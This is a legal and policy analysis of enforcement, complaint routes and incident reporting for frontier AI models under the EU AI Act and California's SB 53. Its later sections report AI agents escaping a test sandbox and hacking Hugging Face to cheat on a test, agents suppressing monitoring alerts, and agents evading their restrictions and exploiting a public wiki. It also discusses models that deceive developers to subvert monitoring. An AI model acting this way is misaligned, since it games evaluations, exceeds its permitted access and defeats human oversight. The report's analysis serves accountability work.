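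Finally, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 percent figure in some press reports is the Act's ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and does not apply to providers of general-purpose models.

The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93. This makes a false answer much easier to punish than a bad judgement about risk. The Commission needs little more than the test results and the company's answer to fine a company for misreporting those results, but to fine it for calling a risk acceptable, the Commission must show that the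 company at least negligently broke a duty, even though competent experts may have disagreed about the risk.

### The provider's right to answer

The implementing regulation also sets out how a provider can defend itself. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file in full. Internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel remain closed.

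The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For other measures, when providers need additional protection, the Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*) gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority must state its reasons and normally hear the company before acting, although it can act first in an emergency.

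In April 2026, *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) from CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, called for significant improvements to the draft regulation, including stronger rights of defence and better protection for the models. The security concern is reasonable because weights copied during an evaluation would be very valuable to a rival or a hostile state, and a company that had switched off its logs might not notice the theft. The regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential, and it lets providers object to an expert they consider unsuitable.

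Outsiders have almost none of these rights. The exception is a company that builds products on another company's model. If its formal complaint leads to proceedings, it may comment before the Commission closes them. Under the European Commission's regulation, researchers who volunteer evidence agree that the provider may get access to it if proceedings follow. They can ask for confidential passages to be protected, but the provider's outside lawyers may still read them. Researchers who depend on that provider for access to its models might therefore hesitate to submit evidence.

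### The first requests for information

Accounts of the Commission's August 2026 requests differ on whom it questioned and about what. On 26 August, Borak (2026), of the regulatory news service MLex, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. This report could suggest that all of them had to answer questions about safety.

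Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 September that the requests mainly concerned copyright and the safety and security of models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). He did not say which companies had received which questions.

An article on the legal website Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The Commission sent one, on safety and security, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal dialogues with the Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview with Commissioner Virkkunen, describes the same two sets, and Regnier's statement is consistent with them. The figure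 of more than 30 therefore most likely refers to the copyright requests. The number of companies questioned about safety is not public.

Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. Mätzler's date is more plausible because Borak reported the requests on 26 August.

The safety questions concerned the content of the model reports. According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked how companies protect their models against theft by people or other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked what access they give external evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. The last question suggests that the Office wants to know whether external evaluations affect companies' decisions.

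Virkkunen said that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some developers in the preceding months. A company that cooperates informally may therefore avoid a formal request. This saves a small office time, but the public cannot tell whether a company avoided one because its answers were good or because it was friendly.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* covers the later requests about the two companies' incidents. In it, Virkkunen says that the industry's warnings about its own products might be part of its marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It needs them to use Article 92 on models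 that it cannot safely run on ordinary computers.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Three months in, the Commission had asked many questions but had not publicly challenged any developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

### When an evaluator disagrees

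Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model in the EU. It hires an independent laboratory to test whether the model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The laboratory concludes that it could, because the safeguards fail when a user splits the request into small, harmless-looking steps. The company believes an amateur would still lack the practical skills, and it calls the risk acceptable in its model report.

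Before release, the disagreement can change the outcome only if the company allows it. The company must take the laboratory's results into account and leave a safety margin. But the laboratory has no veto, and the Code does not require the company to delay the release while the Office considers the dispute.

The Office learns of the disagreement from the company's filing. The company must describe whether and how the laboratory's input influenced its decision, and attach the laboratory's report if it is available and confidentiality agreements allow. If the company has permission to file late, the Office may at first receive only the company's version, and the laboratory's report may arrive up to three weeks after the model goes on sale.

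The Office does not have to act on a model report and has no deadline for responding to one, whereas it has two weeks to act on a qualified alert or close it. The laboratory cannot demand a hearing or a decision. It could write to the Office or to a member of the scientific panel, but its agreement to protect the company's confidential information may limit what it can tell them.

The company would have to answer a request for information. The Office could ask for more samples from the virus tests, the internal discussion of the laboratory's findings and the evidence for the claim about amateurs' practical skills. If the company answered that the laboratory had raised no serious concerns, the Commission could fine it for a misleading answer, even if the company was right about the virus.

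An Article 92 evaluation is the first step in which someone other than the company has legal authority to test the disputed claim. The Office might repeat the laboratory's experiment on a version of the model without safeguards, or give amateurs a harmless substitute task to see how far they get. It would probably not appoint the same laboratory, because the laboratory's recent contract with the company would count against its independence.

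If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could ask the company to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. The company might instead offer to answer biological questions only for customers whose identity it has checked, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. The laboratory would then have changed the outcome without a formal ruling that the model report was wrong. If the evaluation was inconclusive, the company's judgement would probably stand, because the Commission needs a substantiated concern before it can request safeguards.

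The Commission would be unlikely to fine the company for its original judgement if the company had taken the laboratory's report seriously and given defensible reasons for rejecting it. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company had no evidence about amateurs' skills or had left no safety margin.

The laboratory can try to speed up the process by publishing its findings, as far as its confidentiality agreement allows. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment, and their results might give the company reasonable grounds to update its report or give a panel member a reason to draft an alert. The model would stay on sale in the meantime, unless the company withdrew it or the Commission ordered interim measures.

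## Complaints by companies, groups and individuals

A complaint is a filing that the law entitles someone to make. A laboratory that disagrees with a developer can write to the AI Office, but its letter is not a complaint in this sense because no rule entitles the laboratory to send it. A right to file does not by itself include a right to an answer, but EU data-protection law grants both. An authority must tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. The rights in the AI Act are limited by comparison, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded*.

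### Companies that build on a model

Under Article 89 of the AI Act, downstream providers have the right to complain that the provider of a general-purpose AI model has infringed the Act. A downstream provider is a company that offers an AI system that includes an AI model, such as a firm whose legal-research assistant runs on a model from OpenAI. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must give a point of contact at the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the company believes the provider infringed them.

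Recital 162 of the EU AI Act presents these complaints as support for the AI Office's monitoring, which helps explain why the Act gives complainants so few rights of their own.

The European Commission published the details of the procedure on 31 July 2026 in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The channel accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company can use it to dispute a safety claim. The company e-mails a signed form in any official EU language, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider and supplies enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation.

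The complainant receives a reference number, and the Office says it will tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible or outside its remit. It does not promise a decision on the merits or set a deadline for one, so a company with a good complaint may wait indefinitely for an answer.

The company's right to comment before formal proceedings close has limited value, because the company has no right to see the file and may not know how the provider answered. The company gets this right only if the Commission opens proceedings.

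Companies cannot complain anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the personal data in a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused provider can access the file to defend itself. PPC Land describes a complaint about one's own supplier as a commercial decision as much as a legal one. A start-up that depends on one model would probably complain only if it could switch to another.

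A large developer with its own chatbot may also have the right to complain about a rival's model, and would have much less to fear from doing so. The definition of a downstream provider, quoted in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, includes companies that build a system on their own model, and Article 89 does not expressly require complainants to use the model they complain about. The Commission might read the article more narrowly, though.

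### Everyone else

Article 85 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*) allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. Complainants do not have to show that the infringement harmed them. A notice from Latvia's central bank, *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, lists consumers, companies and public-interest organisations among those who may complain.

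The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require it to investigate or to tell the complainant its decision.

It is less clear whether Article 85 covers models. It refers to infringements of "the provisions of this Regulation", which could include the duties of model providers. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85* defines a market surveillance authority as a national body. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority could not decide a complaint about a model report.

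In practice, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, its online form for Article 85 complaints, covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises and expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A member of the public can therefore use the form to complain that ChatGPT, an AI system, does not tell users that they are talking to a machine, but not to complain that OpenAI misjudged the risk of cyberattacks by the underlying model.

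### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It left Articles 85 and 89 unchanged but moved many complaints about AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including critical infrastructure.

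The AI Office may use its powers over these systems after an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens an investigation. It can demand documents and inspect a company's premises, but the complainant cannot make it do either.

A national authority with well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect an infringement involving one of these systems can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. A campaign group could try to persuade its national authority to make such a request, but the authority would not have to share the reply.

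The Omnibus also makes cases about AI systems more visible. If the Office investigates a system and finds no infringement, it must close the case by a decision and publish that decision. The European Commission's regulation on proceedings against model providers also requires a closing decision but contains no duty to publish it. The public could therefore learn why the Office dropped a case about ChatGPT, but perhaps not why it dropped one about the model behind it.

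### When the Commission does nothing

An outsider who gets no answer can first ask for documents. Under the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen, EU resident or company registered in the EU can request a document from the Commission without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. It must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

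A request for a complete model report would probably fail, because the report contains trade secrets and describes safeguards that attackers would like to understand. A researcher is more likely to succeed with a narrower request, such as one for the date the Office received a report or for correspondence about whether a developer qualified for late filing. If the Commission refuses, the researcher can ask it to reconsider and then challenge a second refusal in the EU's General Court. The court would decide whether the Commission must release the document, not whether the model is safe.

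The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, such as unanswered letters or unexplained delays. Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the Ombudsman after contacting the institution. The Ombudsman can recommend that the Commission answer a complaint properly, but cannot order it to investigate a developer.

A Member of the European Parliament has already used this route to complain about possible discrepancies between the AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In response, the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more clarity, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Greater clarity may help people who rely on the Code to judge a developer's conduct, but the complaint did not concern any particular model.

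Suing the Commission over its handling of a developer is much harder. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, people can normally challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it is of direct and individual concern to them. In *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice interpreted "individual concern" strictly, requiring that the decision affect the applicant because of something that sets them apart from everybody else. A German clementine importer could not challenge a Commission decision about import duties, because anyone could enter the same trade.

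This test usually excludes people who complain about widely shared risks. In *Carvalho* (2021), the court rejected a case by families who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak, even though some of them said climate change was already damaging their livelihoods. Someone who feared a cyberattack by an AI model would face the same objection, since millions of others could share that fear. A campaign group representing such people would not gain standing merely by speaking for them.

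Article 265 of the Treaty allows claimants to sue an institution for failing to act, but they must first call on it to act and wait two months. A private claimant can sue only over the failure to adopt a binding act that would be addressed to the claimant or concern them in a similar way. A decision to fine or restrict a developer would be addressed to the developer. The Commission can also end the alleged failure by replying that it will not act.

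A downstream provider has a better argument for standing. In *Metro* (1977), the Court of Justice allowed a wholesaler that had complained about a manufacturer under EU competition rules to challenge the Commission's decision in the manufacturer's favour. The wholesaler lost, but the court examined its arguments. A downstream provider that complained under Article 89 could argue that its right to comment before proceedings close gives it similar standing. That argument would be weaker if the Commission had never opened proceedings, because the right to comment would not have arisen.

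### Complaints about general-purpose models so far

There is no public record of an Article 89 complaint or its outcome. The channel is new, and because the Commission handles complaints confidentially, companies may have filed some that are not public.

An earlier referral came from the Dutch privacy regulator, which in October 2025 published findings on the election advice that chatbots gave to voters. Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, reported that the Commission had received the findings and that they appeared to reveal early violations of the rules for general-purpose models by OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. The Commission could not yet enforce those rules, and it has not publicly tied any later measure to the findings.

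Complaints about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had a faster effect. Users of Musk's social network X began complaining in late December 2025 that an image-editing feature produced sexualised pictures of real people. Dawn's *EU says ‘seriously looking’ into Musk’s Grok AI over sexual deepfakes* quotes a Commission spokesman who called sexual content with childlike images illegal. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

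According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the Commission investigated Grok under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and required X to submit a risk assessment of Grok's functions. It did not use the AI Act. The harm was visible to ordinary users, and the Commission already had powers over X. A challenge to a disputed test of whether a model can help make a virus has neither advantage.

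The Digital Omnibus has since made it easier to complain about tools like this one under the AI Act. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including general tools whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions. Anyone can complain under Article 85 if a system on a large platform breaches that ban.

### Filing a complaint in California

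SB 53 gives the public no right to sue over its transparency duties. Under its penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the act does let whistleblowers sue when a developer violates their rights. This suggests that the legislature deliberately left out a right to sue for the public.

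Members of the public can use an online form to send the California Attorney General a complaint about a business. They do not need to be customers or have any special status, and they can attach evidence, such as evidence that a developer skipped a promised test. The Attorney General represents the people of the state as a whole, so the office does not act as the complainant's lawyer. It can decline to investigate without explaining why, and courts do not normally order it to sue.

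Outsiders also struggle to find out what the Attorney General's office has received. California's public records law exempts complaints to the Attorney General, and the bill digest published by CalMatters lists developers' incident reports and employees' reports under SB 53 as also exempt. Two groups could therefore send the office evidence about the same safety claim without learning of each other.

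The Midas Project, a campaign group, made one of the first public allegations under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The office has not published a finding on the allegation.

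People who say that a model harmed them can sue under California's general law instead. In November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, Lines claims, among other things, that the product had a defective design, that OpenAI negligently failed to warn users and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law.

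That last law might let private plaintiffs enforce SB 53 indirectly. It allows people to sue if they have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice, and a practice may be unlawful because it violates another statute. A plaintiff could argue that SB 53 reserves only its own penalties to the Attorney General, while a developer would reply that the legislature wanted no private enforcement at all. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

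### One safety claim and three challengers

In a hypothetical case, a developer states publicly that its model will not break into computer systems unless a person tells it to. A start-up uses the model in a product that maintains office networks. While repairing one customer's network, the product breaks into a hospital's computers and disables them. A patient's treatment is delayed, and she suffers lasting injuries.

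The start-up has the best technical evidence, because it holds the logs of the attack and the AI Act requires the developer to give it documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. In the EU, it can argue in an Article 89 complaint that the developer failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. But it also has a motive to blame the developer, because the hospital may hold the start-up responsible. The Commission would have to consider whether the start-up had given the model careless instructions or too much access. In California, the start-up could report the developer to the Attorney General or sue over its own losses, but its contract with the developer might limit what it could recover.

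A campaign group that learns of the attack from the press has fewer options. It cannot use either EU complaint channel to allege that the developer misjudged the model's risks. It could try to qualify as a downstream provider by launching a small product that uses the model, although the Commission might treat that as an abuse of the procedure. Otherwise, it can write to the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel and request documents. In California, it could complain to the Attorney General, as the Midas Project might have done, or sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it had lost money or property. In a case brought by the California Medical Association, the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, although time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

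The patient probably knows least about the model, but she has the strongest right to a decision. In California she could sue the developer and the start-up, demand their internal documents and have a court rule on her claim. She would have to prove that a defect or negligence caused her injury, and the court might decide that without ruling on whether the developer's public statement was false.

In the EU, the patient could complain about the start-up's product to a national authority, because the start-up did not develop the underlying model. But the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply before December 2027, so the authority might find no breach. Suing for compensation in a national court would be more useful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. She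 can use these rights only because the attack has already injured her, so they are a poor way to challenge claims about disasters that have not happened.

### Should more people have a right to complain?

Companies that build on a model see how it behaves in daily use and receive technical information that the public lacks, so their complaints are likely to be more useful than those of people who have seen one alarming answer. It is therefore reasonable to demand evidence, but not to exclude university researchers, who may have tested the model far more thoroughly than a company that merely sells a product based on it. Article 89 already requires complainants to give facts and reasons, and the Office could apply the same standard to researchers.

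Workload is a more serious concern. Thousands of similar complaints after a news story could occupy the AI Office's small evaluation unit for weeks. Data-protection authorities, which must tell every complainant the outcome, often say they lack the staff for their caseload. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

Opening Article 89 to researchers would not have to create the same burden. The Office could group similar complaints and reject unsupported ones with a standard reply. It already accepts complaints from anyone about the AI systems it supervises, and it could still decide which cases to investigate. A duty to give short reasons for rejecting a well-supported complaint would require more work than not replying, but far less than a model evaluation.

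Rivals might also use complaints to harm a competitor, for example by announcing one on the day it releases a model. The present rules do little to prevent this, since the businesses allowed to complain include some that compete with the developer, while universities and charities that have no product to sell cannot complain. Complainants cannot see the file, which at least stops them from using a complaint to obtain a competitor's secrets. The Commission could keep that restriction while accepting complaints from anyone who submits evidence that its staff can test.

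## Incident reports

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, while an alert or a complaint gives an authority reasons to think a model is dangerous. If a developer claims that its models cannot leave a test environment and one of them does, the claim is false, however good the tests behind it were. SB 53 and the AI Act both require developers to report certain events, so a developer may have to report evidence against its own safety claim.

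Many safety claims are about probability, and a single event rarely refutes a claim of that kind. If a developer puts the chance of an escape at one in 10,000 test runs, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is just under 10 percent, so one escape could be bad luck. But if the estimate was right and the runs were independent, three or more escapes would occur in only about one in 6,500 sets of 1,000 runs. To test such a claim, an authority needs to know about small, repeated failures and the total number of runs. SB 53 does not require incident reports to cover small, repeated failures or the number of runs.

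### Critical safety incidents in California

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. Harm follows from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A person dies or is injured because of a loss of control over a frontier model.
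4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The injury can be as minor as a broken finger, but there must be one. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, possibly for years. Under the first definition, the developer has no duty to report the theft until someone is hurt, and by then it may be hard to prove that the stolen model was involved.

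The wording on catastrophic risk is ambiguous. It could require a full catastrophe, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, or it could also cover smaller harm from an event that might have become one. The first reading is more natural, since a risk of 50 deaths has not really materialized if nobody has died. LawAI criticises how high the definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold.

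Only the deception category requires no actual harm. Its exception for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately try to elicit deception in these tests, and without the exception they would have to report tests that worked as intended. The act does not say how to measure a material increase in catastrophic risk, or what baseline to use.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the reporting mechanism is meant to ensure that the state tracks "severe or high-risk events", but the definition of a reportable incident is narrower. If a model escapes and hurts nobody, the developer generally has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer.

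### Reporting to Cal OES

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. This duty also applies to smaller frontier developers, although the act's penalty clause does not cover them. The developer may amend its report if it learns more. The act encourages but does not require reports about less powerful models.

When a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has 24 hours from discovering the danger to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, the law applies this deadline only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If someone stole a model's weights and announced plans to use them in an attack, the theft would not meet that definition until someone was hurt, so the deadline would not yet apply. A responsible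 company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

Both deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, which favours companies that monitor their models poorly. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. If the attack had been reportable, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI discovered it, however long its agents had been active.

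Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The act does not require the mechanism to include the cause, the safeguards that failed or the developer's plans to prevent a repeat, but it does not stop Cal OES from asking about them.

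An outsider who uses the portal must also explain why the event qualifies. This is difficult for the deception category, because a researcher who sees a model attacking a website usually cannot tell whether it also deceived its developer. A hospital whose patient was injured could show harm more easily, but might not know which model was responsible.

The act requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but does not define that review or set a deadline for it, and it gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to fix anything. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

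Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a researcher who reports an event cannot use that law to see how the developer described it. The researcher may never learn whether the developer admitted that a safeguard had failed.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult because there are few frontier developers. If only one company had an incident, even a brief description could identify that company, so Cal OES may publish little more than a number. The report also does not have to count events below the legal threshold.

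The same portal accepts large frontier developers' periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act does not require these summaries to list failures, so the state could learn from them about an escape that was not a critical safety incident only if the developer included it in its assessment.

Cal OES may eventually receive fewer reports. It can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards substantially equivalent to or stricter than SB 53's, and developers can then choose to follow those standards instead. The federal standards would not have to require reports to California. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standards would also violate SB 53.

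### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

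- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is broader than SB 53's. It covers serious property damage far below $1 billion and does not require the developer to have lost control of the model. If a criminal used a model to disable a factory, the damage could qualify even though the model had done what its user asked. But the definition does not cover a model deceiving its developer unless one of these harms results, so deception alone might be reportable in California but not in the EU.

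The Code of Practice sets deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger reporting. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline.

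The Code also requires much more information than SB 53. A signatory must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The AI Office can compare this analysis with the company's model report, which had to explain why those safeguards were good enough.

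Signatories of the Code recognise that reporting an event "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. This makes it easier for companies that worry about admitting fault to report doubtful cases, but it does not protect a company if the facts it reports show that it broke the Act.

The public learns less from this system than from California's. The Act does not provide for an annual public summary of these reports, and outsiders have no right to see or comment on them. The Code does require signatories to help users and other third parties report relevant information to the company or the authorities. An outsider can therefore prompt a report, but the provider decides whether it has a duty to file one.

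### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in what should have been an isolated environment. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help them cheat on the test. In its complaint against OpenAI, California put the number of agents at about 700, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

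*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded this event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion is easy to defend for most parts of the definition.

The agents got into the servers of a company that hosts AI models, but there are no reports that this led to death or bodily injury. The event therefore would not have qualified under the first category even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights. It does not qualify under the loss-of-control category for the same reason, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents.

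The catastrophic-risk category is a closer fit, because SB 53 mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The act counts damage to intangible property, which could include stolen data, but nobody has reported losses anywhere near the $1 billion threshold. The state could have taken the broader reading and treated the break-in as a smaller harm from a catastrophic risk, but it would have needed evidence that the same agents could foreseeably have contributed to a catastrophe.

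The state's conclusion is most open to challenge under the deception category. The exception for evaluations does not clearly apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to make models subvert OpenAI's own monitoring. An attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company might also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The difficulty is showing that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Breaking through a technical barrier does not necessarily deceive anyone, and the agents' use of stolen credentials deceived Hugging Face's systems rather than OpenAI. Cheating on the test could count as deceiving OpenAI about their abilities, but the law also requires the deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The event would probably qualify if OpenAI's records showed that the agents had disguised their activity to avoid detection, and if the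 event also showed the required increase in risk.

A later discovery fits the category better. The Associated Press reports that in October OpenAI described agents deployed within the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this outside a test designed to provoke it, the main remaining questions would be whether suppressing an alert is deceptive and whether the behavior showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A supervisor who sees no alert will believe nothing is wrong, so calling the suppression deceptive seems reasonable. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this discovery to Cal OES.

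It is less certain whether the Hugging Face attack meets the EU definition. There was no reported death or serious harm to health, and no sign of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations is possible if the attack exposed personal data and someone had failed to meet their duties under data-protection law. Serious harm to property is also possible, but the AI Act, unlike SB 53, does not specify whether property includes intangibles such as data.

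The Code fits the event much better, because it expressly includes cyberattacks in its category of serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had apparently committed to reporting the event within five days of learning of its models' role. However, a voluntary code cannot add a new kind of serious incident to the Act, so a company that had not signed could still argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49).

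OpenAI could also have relied on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That argument is stronger for the prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was already on sale in the EU. A recital in the Act's preamble also weakens the argument, because it says the reporting duty applies when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. The recital cannot override the exemption, but it supports the view that escapes during development can be reportable.

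OpenAI told the AI Office about its incident. Commission officials said at the end of July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

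### Incidents that outsiders found

Four security researchers discovered another episode, which took place on DseWiki, a German website for software developers that anyone could edit. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site between 11 May and 2 July to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some of these agents also looked for ways around their own restrictions or tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

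On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but declined to say when. Hennis took this to mean that OpenAI had reported the wiki episode. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki episode. This account is more convincing because it distinguishes between the incidents, while Regnier's quoted statement does not identify which one OpenAI reported.

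The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a third event. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

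OpenAI may not have had to report either event. Hennis finds it hard to fit the wiki episode into the Act's definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and there was no obvious serious harm to property. But both events were relevant to OpenAI's claims about how well it monitored and contained its agents. Thousands of agents had used a public website for more than seven weeks, and the public learned of it from researchers.

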